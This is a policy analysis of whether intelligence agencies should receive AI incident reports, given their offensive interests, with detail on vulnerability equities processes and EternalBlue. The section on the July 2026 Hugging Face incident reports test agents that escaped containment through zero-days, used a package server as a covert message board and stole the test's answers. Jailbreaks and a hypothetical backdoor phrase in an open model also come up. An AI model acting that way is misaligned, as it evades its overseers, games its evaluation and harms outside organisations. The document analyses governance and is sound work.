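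The best objection is that the agency will normally have no chance to choose between fixing a flaw and exploiting it. A developer that finds a flaw in someone else's software will normally tell the maker directly, so the maker is already preparing a patch by the time the agency reads about it. This objection is persuasive as long as developers remain free to contact the makers first. It fails if the agency receives the report before anyone else and can order the developer to keep quiet. It also fails where the remedy is a warning or a pause that the government itself influences.

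So the conflict is real, but only for reports that are useful for attack and whose remedy the agency can delay, prevent or shape.

The committee also offers six questions for judging how severe a conflict is. Three concern the likelihood of undue influence: how valuable the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the decision-maker has. The value of the secondary interest is high for an unpatched flaw in widespread software and close to zero for an unfinished form. The contracts, the agreements for classified networks and the reported presence of Anthropic's engineers at the NSA show that the relationship is already close. Discretion is wide because no published rule limits what the recipient may do. In a clinical trial, by contrast, an independent board often monitors the safety data, which limits what the lead researcher can decide alone.

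The other three questions concern the harm that could result: the value of the primary interest, how many people a bad decision would affect, and how accountable the decision-maker is. Keeping other people's computers secure is important, and a flaw in common software can affect thousands of organisations at once. Accountability looks weak from outside. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have urged the Pentagon to tell the public more about its renamed AI office, as the office did under its old name. The public's view is incomplete, because congressional committees and inspectors general can see classified work. But the committee says reviewers reduce the danger only if they are effective, independent and free of conflicts themselves.

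By this test, a report of a software flaw that can still be exploited creates a severe conflict of interest for an agency that also conducts offensive operations, while a report of an AI agent that filled in the wrong form creates almost no conflict.

### The case for security agencies as recipients

An agency with a severe conflict of interest could still be the right one to receive reports. The committee allows conflicts to continue when the expected benefits outweigh the risks and safeguards have reduced those risks. In its example, a medical centre might let a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery help to develop the treatment and design the first trial, because no one else knows enough to ensure that doctors administer it safely.

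Supporters of the current arrangement can make the same case for intelligence agencies. A developer can see what its own model did but not whether a foreign intelligence service is already using the same flaw, because the evidence for that is usually classified and comes from intercepted messages or from inside the adversary's networks. An agency with both the developer's report and that evidence would know that a patch is urgent. Some of the systems that need patching are also classified, so only people with clearances can work on them.

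An agency could also help identify who was responsible for an incident. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, the public didn't yet know that the intruder was a set of OpenAI's models under test. The right response would have been quite different if a hostile government had been responsible, and intelligence agencies are better placed than a software company to tell the two apart. Reporting directly to an agency would also be faster, because each extra office a report passes through adds delay.

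In 2008, two associations of American universities and medical colleges proposed that an institution with a financial conflict should not do research on human subjects unless there was a compelling case for an exception. Under the University of Rochester's policy, which the committee also describes, it counts in favour of going ahead if the people or resources are essential and "not readily available elsewhere". The case for the security agencies depends on the same condition, so their supporters would have to show that nobody else could do the work.

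For most incidents that seems doubtful. Civilian officials can hold security clearances too, and CISA exists to warn civilian networks. CISA was handicapped in April because it lacked access to Mythos while the NSA had it, but that resulted from decisions about who should get the model, which can be reversed. A civilian recipient could also ask the NSA a specific question, such as whether anyone is exploiting a particular flaw, without giving it a standing right to read every report. Clearances and threat intelligence are good reasons to give the security agencies some reports quickly. They are weaker reasons to make those agencies the first recipient of every report, and they do not justify letting those agencies alone decide whether anyone else hears of it.

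Weapons are a partial exception. If a model gave dangerous help with a nerve agent, the people able to judge the danger might work mainly in classified laboratories. Agencies are also less tempted to use such a report offensively, because the law bans offensive use of these weapons.

### Why flaws and capabilities differ

Mitigation and offensive use conflict when a report describes a software flaw, because a patch stops attacks through that flaw on every machine that installs it, whether the attacker is a criminal or the NSA. An agency can't fix the flaw for its own citizens and still exploit it against adversaries who run the same software. Governments have created formal reviews, called equities processes, to decide whether to have a flaw fixed or keep it for offensive use.

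A patch ends a flaw's value gradually, because some users update within hours and others take years. A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was. An agency could therefore use a flaw during the normal interval between its discovery and its repair without slowing the repair. This would not directly weaken anyone's defences, but it would give the agency a reason to prefer a longer interval.

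Capabilities work differently, because a developer can block public access to a capability without removing it from the model. Suppose a developer reports that its model can break into corporate networks, then adds a filter that blocks such requests from the public. The developer can still supply the model without the filter to an agency that asks for it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) observed that models are particularly able to carry out complex attacks when the safeguards are off.

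The agency may even benefit from the safeguard. If criminals and foreign governments can't use the public model for hacking and the agency can use the unrestricted one, the agency has an advantage it would lack without the filter, and so a reason to support this kind of mitigation. It might use the report to look for models worth acquiring. Developers could reasonably object to a safety channel being used for procurement, but this use leaves the public no less safe from the model than before.

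Mitigation and offensive use are compatible only if the safeguard is left out of the agency's version of the model. A developer can easily switch off filters for one customer, but refusals trained into the model are harder to remove and may persist in the agency's version. The Pentagon complained of such refusals in its dispute with Anthropic. An agency whose version still refused its requests would have a reason to argue that the safeguard was excessive.

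The two aims also compete when the right remedy is to remove the capability. A developer might retrain a model so that it can no longer write attack code, or withdraw the model, leaving no unrestricted version to supply. An agency that wanted the capability would have an interest in concluding that a milder remedy was enough. It might also have a good defensive argument, since a model that finds flaws can help security teams fix them before attackers exploit them. OpenAI (2026) made that argument after the July incident and gave Hugging Face access to its cyber models to help the company improve its defences. If an agency made the same argument, an outsider could not tell whether its motive was defensive or offensive.

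Pausing the training of a new model has a similar effect, because it delays the next improvement for everyone, including the agency. In late August OpenAI was still holding back some model work and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reconsidered its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agency waiting for that model would have had a reason to judge the remaining danger acceptable. So would an official who only worried about falling behind China, so it can be hard to distinguish an offensive interest from ordinary concern about competition.

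A public warning that AI agents are using a particular method of attack helps defenders everywhere, including those in countries where American agencies want to use the same method. It may also reveal what an agency knows and how it found out. Intelligence agencies have sound reasons for keeping sources secret, so they will often favour a narrower warning than a civilian agency would, even when no agency plans to use the method.

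As with a software flaw, mitigation and offensive use compete directly when a report describes a flaw in an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. For example, a developer might discover a hidden phrase that makes agents built on a popular open model obey whoever sends it. If companies in many countries and some hostile hacking groups use the model, a public warning would let all of them protect themselves. If the agency kept the flaw secret, the companies would stay exposed, but the agency could take control of its adversaries' agents.

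Jailbreaks lie somewhere between flaws and capabilities. An agency that already has an unrestricted model doesn't need them, but one whose supplier refuses certain uses might want them very much. The same prompt might also work on other companies' models, and if so, a delay in telling those companies would leave their users at risk.

### What each kind of report is worth

The table sets out these differences. The lifetimes are rough estimates based on how each remedy works.

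| Content of the report | Value for attack | When the value expires | What exploitation might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed action without hacking, such as a false form | Very low | Almost at once | Classification to avoid embarrassment |
| Failure of containment | Low to moderate; shows how agents escape similar controls | When others strengthen their controls, often months | Requests for full logs beyond what the investigation needs |
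| Flaw in another company's software | High | Machine by machine as users patch, from days to years | Delay in telling the maker; classification |
| Flaw in an open model that adversaries use | High | When users change versions; old copies may survive for years | Silence towards other users; classification |
| Jailbreak | Moderate; higher for an agency without an unrestricted model | When the developer blocks it, often days or weeks, though variants may work | Delay in telling the developer or its competitors |
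| Test results on hacking skill | Moderate; shows which model is worth having | When other models catch up, perhaps months | Request for access; procurement favour |
| Test results on biological or chemical weapons | Low for lawful purposes | Months or years | Excessive classification; access for work wrongly labelled defensive |
| Model weights | Very high | When better models appear | Demand for a copy as "evidence" |

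A procurement favour is an advantage in government buying, such as a contract or the removal of a ban, that an agency offers in return for access. Agencies that buy models normally negotiate for access. This becomes exploitation if the agency learned from a safety report what to ask for, or if it treats the incident more leniently in return for access.

All the signs in the last column also have innocent explanations. Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready, because announcing it earlier would help criminals. Investigators need logs, and secrecy may protect a victim. An agency that wanted to keep a flaw for its own use could give the same reasons, which is why the committee preferred rules about situations to inquiries into motives.

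A collection of reports may be more useful than the separate items in the table. Hoefer expects a large collection to show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures and which behaviours tend to occur together. Evaluators and insurers could use these patterns to prevent accidents, and an agency could use them to plan attacks on an adversary's AI systems, which may have the same weaknesses. The patterns would stay useful for longer than knowledge of any one flaw, even though no single developer would have disclosed anything very sensitive.

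### One incident, several kinds of information

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how a single incident report can mix information of very different value. The test, ExploitGym, involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. According to OpenAI, the models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores and relays them.

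The models found a zero-day in Artifactory, used it to start moving through OpenAI's research network, and kept going until they reached a machine with internet access. They then combined stolen credentials with more zero-days, ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and took the test's answers from Hugging Face's production database.

A report on this incident would first describe a failure of containment. The agents had used Artifactory as an improvised message board before they exploited it to escape, and OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios. The remedies were better monitoring and stricter controls on the test environment, which OpenAI accepted would slow its research. An agency that pursues offensive AI loses nothing when such failures are reported and fixed, and Just Security treats the summer's incidents as warning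 shots for governments that plan to use hacking agents.

The flaws in Artifactory are different, because anyone who had the full details before the patch could have used them against other organisations that ran the program. When OpenAI published its account on 21 July, it had told the program's maker about the zero-day, but the two companies were still working on a patch. The account didn't name the product. OpenAI named it a week later, by which time a patch was available. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points out that the release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight separate flaws.

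JFrog said that customers using its cloud service were already protected, but those running Artifactory on their own machines had to install the new version themselves, so the danger declined unevenly. On 31 July, the Dutch government's cyber security centre (NCSC) announced the fix in *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026). The defensive route worked properly here, because the finder told JFrog, JFrog released a patch, and a public body told the public.

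Attackers do want flaws in this program. In September, Canada's cyber security agency, the Cyber Centre, reported in its *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) that somebody was exploiting a different flaw in Artifactory. That flaw affected versions older than 7.161.20, and the July patch was version 7.161.15, so even customers who had installed the patch needed to update again.

The report would also reveal stolen or exposed passwords. OpenAI found that its models had used credentials for four accounts on four other services, including one they used to relay traffic and another they used to store data. An attacker could use such a password only until the owner changed it. Protecting the account therefore requires telling the owner quickly, but an agency that wanted to use it would need the owner to remain unaware.

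Finally, a reader learns what OpenAI's models can do. An unreleased prototype, together with GPT-5.6 Sol, can find unknown flaws and combine them into an attack without seeing the target's source code. OpenAI said it had never intended to release the prototype. After the incident it deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. An agency interested in attack would have had reason to regret OpenAI's decision and ask for access. OpenAI might still have been able to grant it, because it had encrypted the prototype and did not say it had deleted it.

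If the report had gone first to an agency with an offensive mission, under a rule that OpenAI must wait for instructions, the agency could have shared the lessons about containment immediately and withheld the flaws in Artifactory for a month. It could also have classified the product's name and asked to evaluate the prototype. It could have defended the delay as a precaution against criminals and the evaluation as a safety test, and few outsiders could have contradicted it.

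Nothing like this happened, as far as public accounts show. OpenAI told JFrog directly, and Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI's first notice. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how an American agency would handle a report, though it is good evidence of what a report can contain. It also supports the objection that agencies have little to decide when a developer contacts the software's maker directly.

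The European AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the same incident insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. The office has no military or intelligence mission, and it still wanted to know more than the developer had volunteered. The same demand from an American security agency would therefore, on its own, be little evidence of the agency's intentions. Stronger evidence would be whether it asked for the working attack code or the prototype itself, and whether the software's maker had already heard about the flaw.

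## How do governments choose between repairing a software flaw and keeping it?

OpenAI reported the flaws in Artifactory directly to JFrog, so no government had to decide what to do with them. When an American agency discovers a zero-day, the government has to decide whether to have it repaired or keep it. Since 2010 it has had a formal procedure for this, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw, such as protecting hospitals or spying on a foreign ministry. The VEP covers software flaws, not AI capabilities, though some people have proposed a similar board for those.

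### How the American process works

The Bush administration called for such a procedure in 2008, and officials completed the first version in February 2010. The public heard little about it until April 2014, when Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, and exploited it for about two years. The NSA denied this. The White House then described its criteria in a blog post and said it had reinvigorated the process.

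In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking the NSA's hacking tools. After the leak, demands for openness grew (Dark Reading, 2017) and attackers used lost American tools on a large scale (The Washington Times, 2017). On 15 November 2017 the first Trump administration published an unclassified charter for deciding whether to repair or keep software flaws. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017).

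Under the charter, a flaw goes through these steps:

1. An agency that discovers a new flaw submits it to the process's secretariat, which the NSA runs. The agency describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object.
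3. If an agency objects, experts from both sides meet within seven business days and try to agree.
4. If they can't agree, the Equities Review Board decides by consensus, or by majority vote if it has to.
5. An agency that disagrees with the board has five business days to appeal to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, an agency tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

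The board has members from ten departments and agencies: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense, Commerce and the CIA. The NSA and Cyber Command are represented through the Defense Department. A White House official directs the process.

The agencies that hack are a minority on the board. Defense, the CIA, the intelligence director's office and Justice (which includes the FBI) have the most obvious reasons to keep a flaw, and the other six members mostly have reasons to fix it. But the board can vote only on flaws that an agency submits, and the agency that finds the most flaws also runs the secretariat.

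The charter gives the board four groups of questions. On defence, members ask how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether users would install a patch. On intelligence and operations, they ask how useful the flaw is against important targets and whether the agency has another way in. They must also consider how the government's relations with companies and with other countries would change if people learned it had known about the flaw. The charter assigns no weights to these questions, so two careful boards could reach opposite decisions about the same flaw.

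The board can also compromise by telling users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, secretly warning allied governments, or restricting how American agencies use the flaw.

The charter's largest gap is its exception for flaws subject to "partner agreements and sensitive operations". An agency keeps its own list of these flaws and reports them to the head of the board, while the other members learn only the number. The details are in a classified annex. The exception could cover a flaw that an allied spy service shared in confidence, or one that a company supplied under a contract forbidding disclosure.

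An earlier case shows how a contract can keep a flaw out of review. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock the iPhone of a gunman who had carried out an attack in San Bernardino, California. The bureau said it couldn't submit the flaw to the VEP because it had paid to use the company's tool but hadn't bought the technical details.

The process is also executive policy, so a president can change it without asking Congress.

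### What the government has disclosed about its decisions

In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The remaining 9% included flaws that makers had fixed before the agency could notify them and those it kept for national security reasons.

The NSA gave the percentage without a total, so the remaining 9% could be a handful of flaws or hundreds. It also didn't rank the flaws by importance. An agency could disclose 91 minor flaws, keep nine that give access to every Windows computer, and still report 91%. Reuters pointed out at the time that the NSA didn't say whether it had used the flaws for attack before disclosing them.

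The first public annual figures are for the fiscal year that ended in September 2023. According to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public that year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsidered from earlier years. So the yearly reviews do sometimes lead to disclosure, and some of the flaws went unreported to their makers for a long time.

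The appendix does not say how many flaws the agencies kept, so the disclosure rate can't be calculated. If the old rate of 91% still applied, the agencies would have kept about four flaws and disclosed 39, but nothing in the figures supports that assumption. The office also didn't know how many of the 39 flaws the makers had patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. Without it, the agencies can't know how much their disclosures reduced the danger.

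Congress learns more than the public does. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the intelligence committees must receive classified counts of the flaws submitted for review and the flaws that agencies excluded from review. Jay Clayton's office compiles these figures.

Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated in 2016 that the government was keeping dozens of zero-days, not thousands. His estimate relied on public statements and leaks, and it predates AI models that can find flaws in bulk.

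The NSA has sometimes disclosed valuable flaws openly. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows 10. OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities, the Search for Buried Treasure, and the US Government* (2020) urged readers to patch the flaw before reading on, and the *Washington Post* called the disclosure a major shift in the agency's approach. One disclosure can't establish a general policy, but an agency interested only in spying would have wanted to keep this flaw.

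### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was the NSA's name for a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let an attacker run code on a machine over the network without a password. Citing former officials, the *Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and had told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool.

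Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread, encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before a British researcher found a way to stop it. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

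In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital trusts in the National Health Service. The National Audit Office estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and the health department put the cost at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage go as high as $4 billion, though nobody has a reliable total. In June 2017 Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in another attack, NotPetya, which the White House estimated caused $10 billion of damage. NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords, so only part of that damage came from the NSA's tool.

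Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that governments should report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling them. The NSA's defenders could answer that a patch had been available for two months when WannaCry struck. If the agency had disclosed the flaw in 2012, many organisations would still have been slow to patch, but most of those would have replaced or updated their computers by 2017, and the attackers would have had to build the tool themselves.

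The government has never said whether it reviewed EternalBlue under the VEP. Either officials reviewed it and approved several more years of use, or one of the most dangerous flaws of the decade never went through the process.

### The British process

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own equities process in November 2018. Like the NSA, GCHQ has two missions. It spies on foreign networks, and its National Cyber Security Centre protects British ones.

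British officials start from the position that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest, and anyone who wants to keep one has to make the case for it. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the cyber security centre, looks at each flaw first. If the experts can't agree to disclose it, the case goes to an Equity Board, which brings in other departments as needed. The head of the cyber security centre chairs a committee that oversees the process, and can refer a difficult case to the director of GCHQ and then to the foreign secretary. When a flaw is kept, officials review that decision within 12 months.

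The American process gives more departments a permanent seat than the British one does, so the Treasury or Commerce can object without waiting for an invitation. In Britain, the defenders have a stronger position inside the agency, and an outside official, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, checks how the process works as well as overseeing the intelligence agencies' use of their surveillance powers. The American charter has no equivalent of the Commissioner, although inspectors general and the congressional committees can ask questions.

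The British process has exceptions too. GCHQ doesn't review a flaw that a partner has already considered under a similar process, so a flaw that the NSA shared with GCHQ might be reviewed only in the United States. GCHQ can also skip the review for flaws in products whose makers no longer support them. Its description of the process doesn't include the number of flaws it keeps, so outsiders can't compare the results of the two systems.

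### A simple model of the decision

A simple model shows how much the decision depends on who makes it. Suppose a flaw is worth V per year to an agency that keeps it. If the chance that an adversary finds the same flaw within the year is r, and the resulting harm would be H, then the expected harm of keeping the flaw for a year is r × H.

An agency may not count all of that harm. It might ignore damage to foreign hospitals, or discount damage to companies because its own budget and reputation depend on intelligence. Let a be the share it does count, from 0 to 1. The agency keeps the flaw when

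V > a × r × H.

As an example, we set V at 10 and H at 200, in arbitrary units, and compare an agency that counts all the harm (a = 1) with one that counts half (a = 0.5). We invented these values of V, H and a, but there are two well-known estimates of r from 2017.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND research institute, examined about 200 zero-days from a private group that developed tools to exploit them. It estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android. It estimated that 15 to 20% of flaws are each found independently by at least two people within a year.

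| Yearly chance of rediscovery (r) | Harm counted if a = 1 | Decision | Harm counted if a = 0.5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 11.4 | Disclose | 5.7 | Keep |
| 15% (Herr, Schneier and Morris, low) | 30 | Disclose | 15 | Disclose |
| 20% (Herr, Schneier and Morris, high) | 40 | Disclose | 20 | Disclose |

At RAND's rate, the agency that counts all the harm discloses the flaw and the agency that counts half keeps it, even though they have the same facts. A conflict of interest could therefore affect the result without either agency breaking a rule. At the higher rates, both agencies disclose.

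More generally, with these numbers, an agency with a = 1 should disclose the flaw once r passes 5%, and an agency with a = 0.5 should disclose it once r passes 10%. Their decisions differ only when r is between 5% and 10%. But even at r = 15%, an agency that counts less than a third of the harm still keeps the flaw.

The two studies examined different kinds of flaws, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. The flaws RAND studied came from professionals who wanted to keep them secret for years. Herr and his colleagues used records of flaws in popular programs that had been reported to the software makers. Many researchers compete for rewards for finding such flaws. An agency's collection is probably more like RAND's, unless it contains many browser flaws.

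Each figure only approximates r in the model. Counting discoveries by friendly researchers, who report a flaw to its maker and so end its value without harming anyone, pushes both figures too high. Both also leave out adversaries who find a flaw and say nothing, which pushes them too low.

They also leave out theft, which is how North Korea got EternalBlue, and the chance that an adversary learns of a flaw by watching an agency use it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group linked to China had used versions of NSA tools in 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools from an NSA attack. An agency that used only a rediscovery estimate for r would therefore underestimate the danger of its own operations.

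The risk also grows over time. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for roughly five years. If r stays constant, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within that time is about 25% at RAND's rate, 56% if r is 15% and 67% if r is 20%. The yearly review matters because a flaw that was worth keeping in its first year may not be worth keeping after an adversary gets better at finding flaws.

### What AI does to the chance of rediscovery

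AI models have made such improvements much faster. Monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google research described in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (2026) quotes a report that Microsoft's September update fixed about 972 flaws, a record. If many people search the same code with similar models, they should find some of the same flaws, which should raise r.

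Adversaries can also use AI to search for flaws. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that in a joint statement in June, the intelligence and cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said they expected advanced AI hacking abilities to become widely available within months. The head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate signed the statement, so the NSA can hardly assume that its rivals will be slow to find the flaws it keeps. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, an open model that people can run without the developer watching, to find new flaws.

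There is also some evidence of attackers doing this. In May, Google reported with high confidence that hackers had used an AI model to discover a zero-day and build a tool to exploit it, according to Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026). Attackers exploited an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026. But Google's researchers thought most of the overall growth in exploitation came from "n-days", flaws that are already public, so the figures don't show that attackers are rediscovering secret flaws much more often.

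The most direct evidence, however, suggests that overlap is low. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, built an AI system called NOVA and ran it on 3,915 open-source projects for two months. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports that NOVA found 14,090 flaws, of which only 85 (0.6%) matched anything in the public record. Most of those 85 became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them.

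A match rate of 0.6% is only weak evidence that software contains so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one. The public record leaves out flaws that others have found and kept secret, and those that makers are still fixing. NOVA may also have been the first capable system to examine many of these projects, and a second system might find many of the same flaws. The company hasn't named the affected projects, so outsiders can't check.

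A second search of the same code would be a better test. In the Federal News Network article, an executive of the security company Xint wrote that his team had reproduced flaws that Anthropic's Mythos found in FreeBSD and FFmpeg, two widely used open-source programs, and had discovered 12 more zero-days in the same code. If that's true, other tools can find flaws that Mythos finds, as well as some that it misses. But this is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it's easier to reproduce a flaw after someone has announced roughly where it is.

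The benefit of fixing a flaw depends on how many others there are, according to Dan Geer, a security expert quoted by OODA Loop. Fixing one of six flaws in a program clearly helps, but fixing one of six thousand makes no noticeable difference, because attackers can use another. Likewise, an agency loses little by disclosing one flaw if it can easily find a replacement. With so many flaws, V and H in the model would both fall. If they fell by the same proportion, the decision would depend on a and r exactly as before.

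V may be falling faster than H, at least for ordinary flaws, because AI makes searching for them cheap. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a Microsoft test in which an AI tool took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to check each suspected flaw in Linux. If V fell from 10 to 5 and H stayed at 200, even the agency that counts half the harm would disclose the flaw at RAND's old rate of 5.7%. It would also disclose if r doubled to 11.4% and V stayed at 10.

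Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file transfer tool curl, said that flaws found by AI tend to be exotic and hard to exploit, according to Republic World's *AI-Discovered Bugs May Soon Trigger Fresh Disruptions, Cyber Experts Say*. But half of the flaws that Google attributed to AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google cautioned that this difference largely reflects where researchers choose to point their AI agents. Attackers have exploited only 0.23% of all the flaws disclosed in 2026.

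AI also makes disclosure riskier, because a patch can reveal the flaw and models can now build a working attack within hours, according to Republic World's report. Palo Alto Networks estimates that organisations take 55 days on average to install a patch. This danger is a weak reason for an agency to keep a flaw secret, because users face it whenever the patch comes out, and waiting adds the risk that an adversary finds the flaw first.

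So AI has probably raised r, particularly for popular software that many people now scan. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2017 studies with AI-found flaws, though, so we don't know whether r is slightly higher or several times higher. The members of a VEP review would have to guess, and some could guess better than others. CISA, for example, didn't have access to Mythos in April, so it couldn't test how easily the model found a given flaw.

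### Do AI-found flaws enter the process?

The charter's rules are the same however an agency discovers a flaw. If the NSA finds one by running Mythos on Microsoft's software, it should submit the flaw for review as if an employee had found it. Officials told Bloomberg about such tests but didn't say which flaws the model had found or whether the NSA already knew about them, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. If the agency already knew about some of them, it had been keeping flaws that a commercial model could rediscover.

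Most flaws found by AI never reach the VEP, because private companies find them and report them directly to the software's makers. ProPublica describes dozens of Microsoft engineers meeting in May to deal with the flaws that Mythos was finding in their code. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to Mythos, found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to the Times Leader editorial. The VEP, which disclosed 39 flaws in a year, relies on a board of senior officials who debate flaws one at a time, and it could not handle even a small part of the new volume.

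The government has built a separate channel for that volume, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. The June executive order called for it, and it opened on 14 July. It is in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had overstated what the clearinghouse could do, though it might help organisations decide what to patch first.

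Under its published design, Gold Eagle sends reported flaws to be repaired. Its software checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and opens a case in the system that CISA uses to coordinate fixes with software makers, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that a CISA official said in October that the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. He added that most flaws "can be safely ignored". Somebody will therefore have to pick out the dangerous ones, and a list of dangerous unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

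No public rule keeps the Pentagon or the NSA from using that list. The White House order provides for limits on use and disclosure when developers give the government access to their models, but its paragraph on the clearinghouse sets no such limits and doesn't mention the VEP. At the launch, the administration hadn't explained how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run daily operations, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

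Civilian agencies already follow a stricter rule for a narrower group of reports, those about flaws in their own systems. Since 2020, CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* has required them to publish policies telling outsiders how to report these flaws. While the directive was still a draft, CISA (2019) summarised one of its principles as "Defense, not offense", meaning that agencies would use the reports for defence and would not send them to the VEP. HackerOne's *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, a vendor's summary, lists the same prohibition, and the Congressional Research Service also treats these reporting policies and the VEP as separate.

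CISA evidently thought that people who report a flaw should know that nobody will consider using it in an attack. But the directive doesn't cover national security systems or certain systems of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It also concerns flaws in the government's own computers, so it wouldn't protect a developer that told the NSA or the Super Intelligence Force about a flaw in another company's software.

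A flaw described in an AI incident report would reach the VEP only if the receiving agency submitted it. If the agency received the report under a confidentiality agreement with the developer, it could claim the charter's exception for partner agreements and withhold the flaw from the VEP. The developer can't check whether the exception applies to its report, because the annex is classified.

The charter also covers only flaws that are not "publicly known", and it defines a flaw as publicly known once the maker is aware of it. This definition makes sense if the only question is whether to tell the maker. But when a developer reports a flaw to the maker and an agency on the same day, as a careful developer would, the charter does not cover the flaw, even though no patch exists and the public knows nothing about it. The Artifactory zero-day was in this position in July 2026, while JFrog was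 working on a patch. If the NSA had received the details then, the charter would not have required anyone to review whether the agency could use them.

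## Have agencies turned defensive information or advice to attack before?

Two cases suggest that agencies sometimes take advantage of gaps in their charters to use defensive information or advice for attack. China's main civilian intelligence service runs a public database of software flaws, and researchers found signs that it delayed publishing flaws its hackers could use. In the United States, the NSA helped write an encryption standard that very probably contained a back door, a hidden weakness that lets whoever planted it read protected messages. But the NSA has also reported valuable flaws so that they could be fixed.

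### China's reporting rules

Since 1 September 2021, companies that make software or hardware for the Chinese market have had to report newly discovered flaws in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) sets out the duties and penalties. The authorities can fine a maker 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (then about $8,000 to $77,000) for refusing to comply. Researchers need the authorities' agreement to publish a flaw before the maker has fixed it, and they may share unpublished details abroad only with the maker. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists the two-day duty as current.

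The Chinese government presents the rules as defensive. The 2019 draft, translated into English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), listed prompt patching among its aims. According to Cimpanu (2022), in *Microsoft says Chinese APTs used the most zero-days last year*, officials answered critics of the final version by saying they wanted an accurate index of flaws and wanted to stop companies from leaving users exposed. These aims are plausible. In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, even the critics Cary and Del Rosso (2023) accept that the system could help Chinese security firms detect attacks before a patch exists.

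Cary and Del Rosso traced where a report can go after a company files it:

1. The industry ministry must share it with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to computer emergencies.
2. CNCERT/CC runs its own database of flaws and passes reports to partner organisations, which are supposed to use them to protect their customers.
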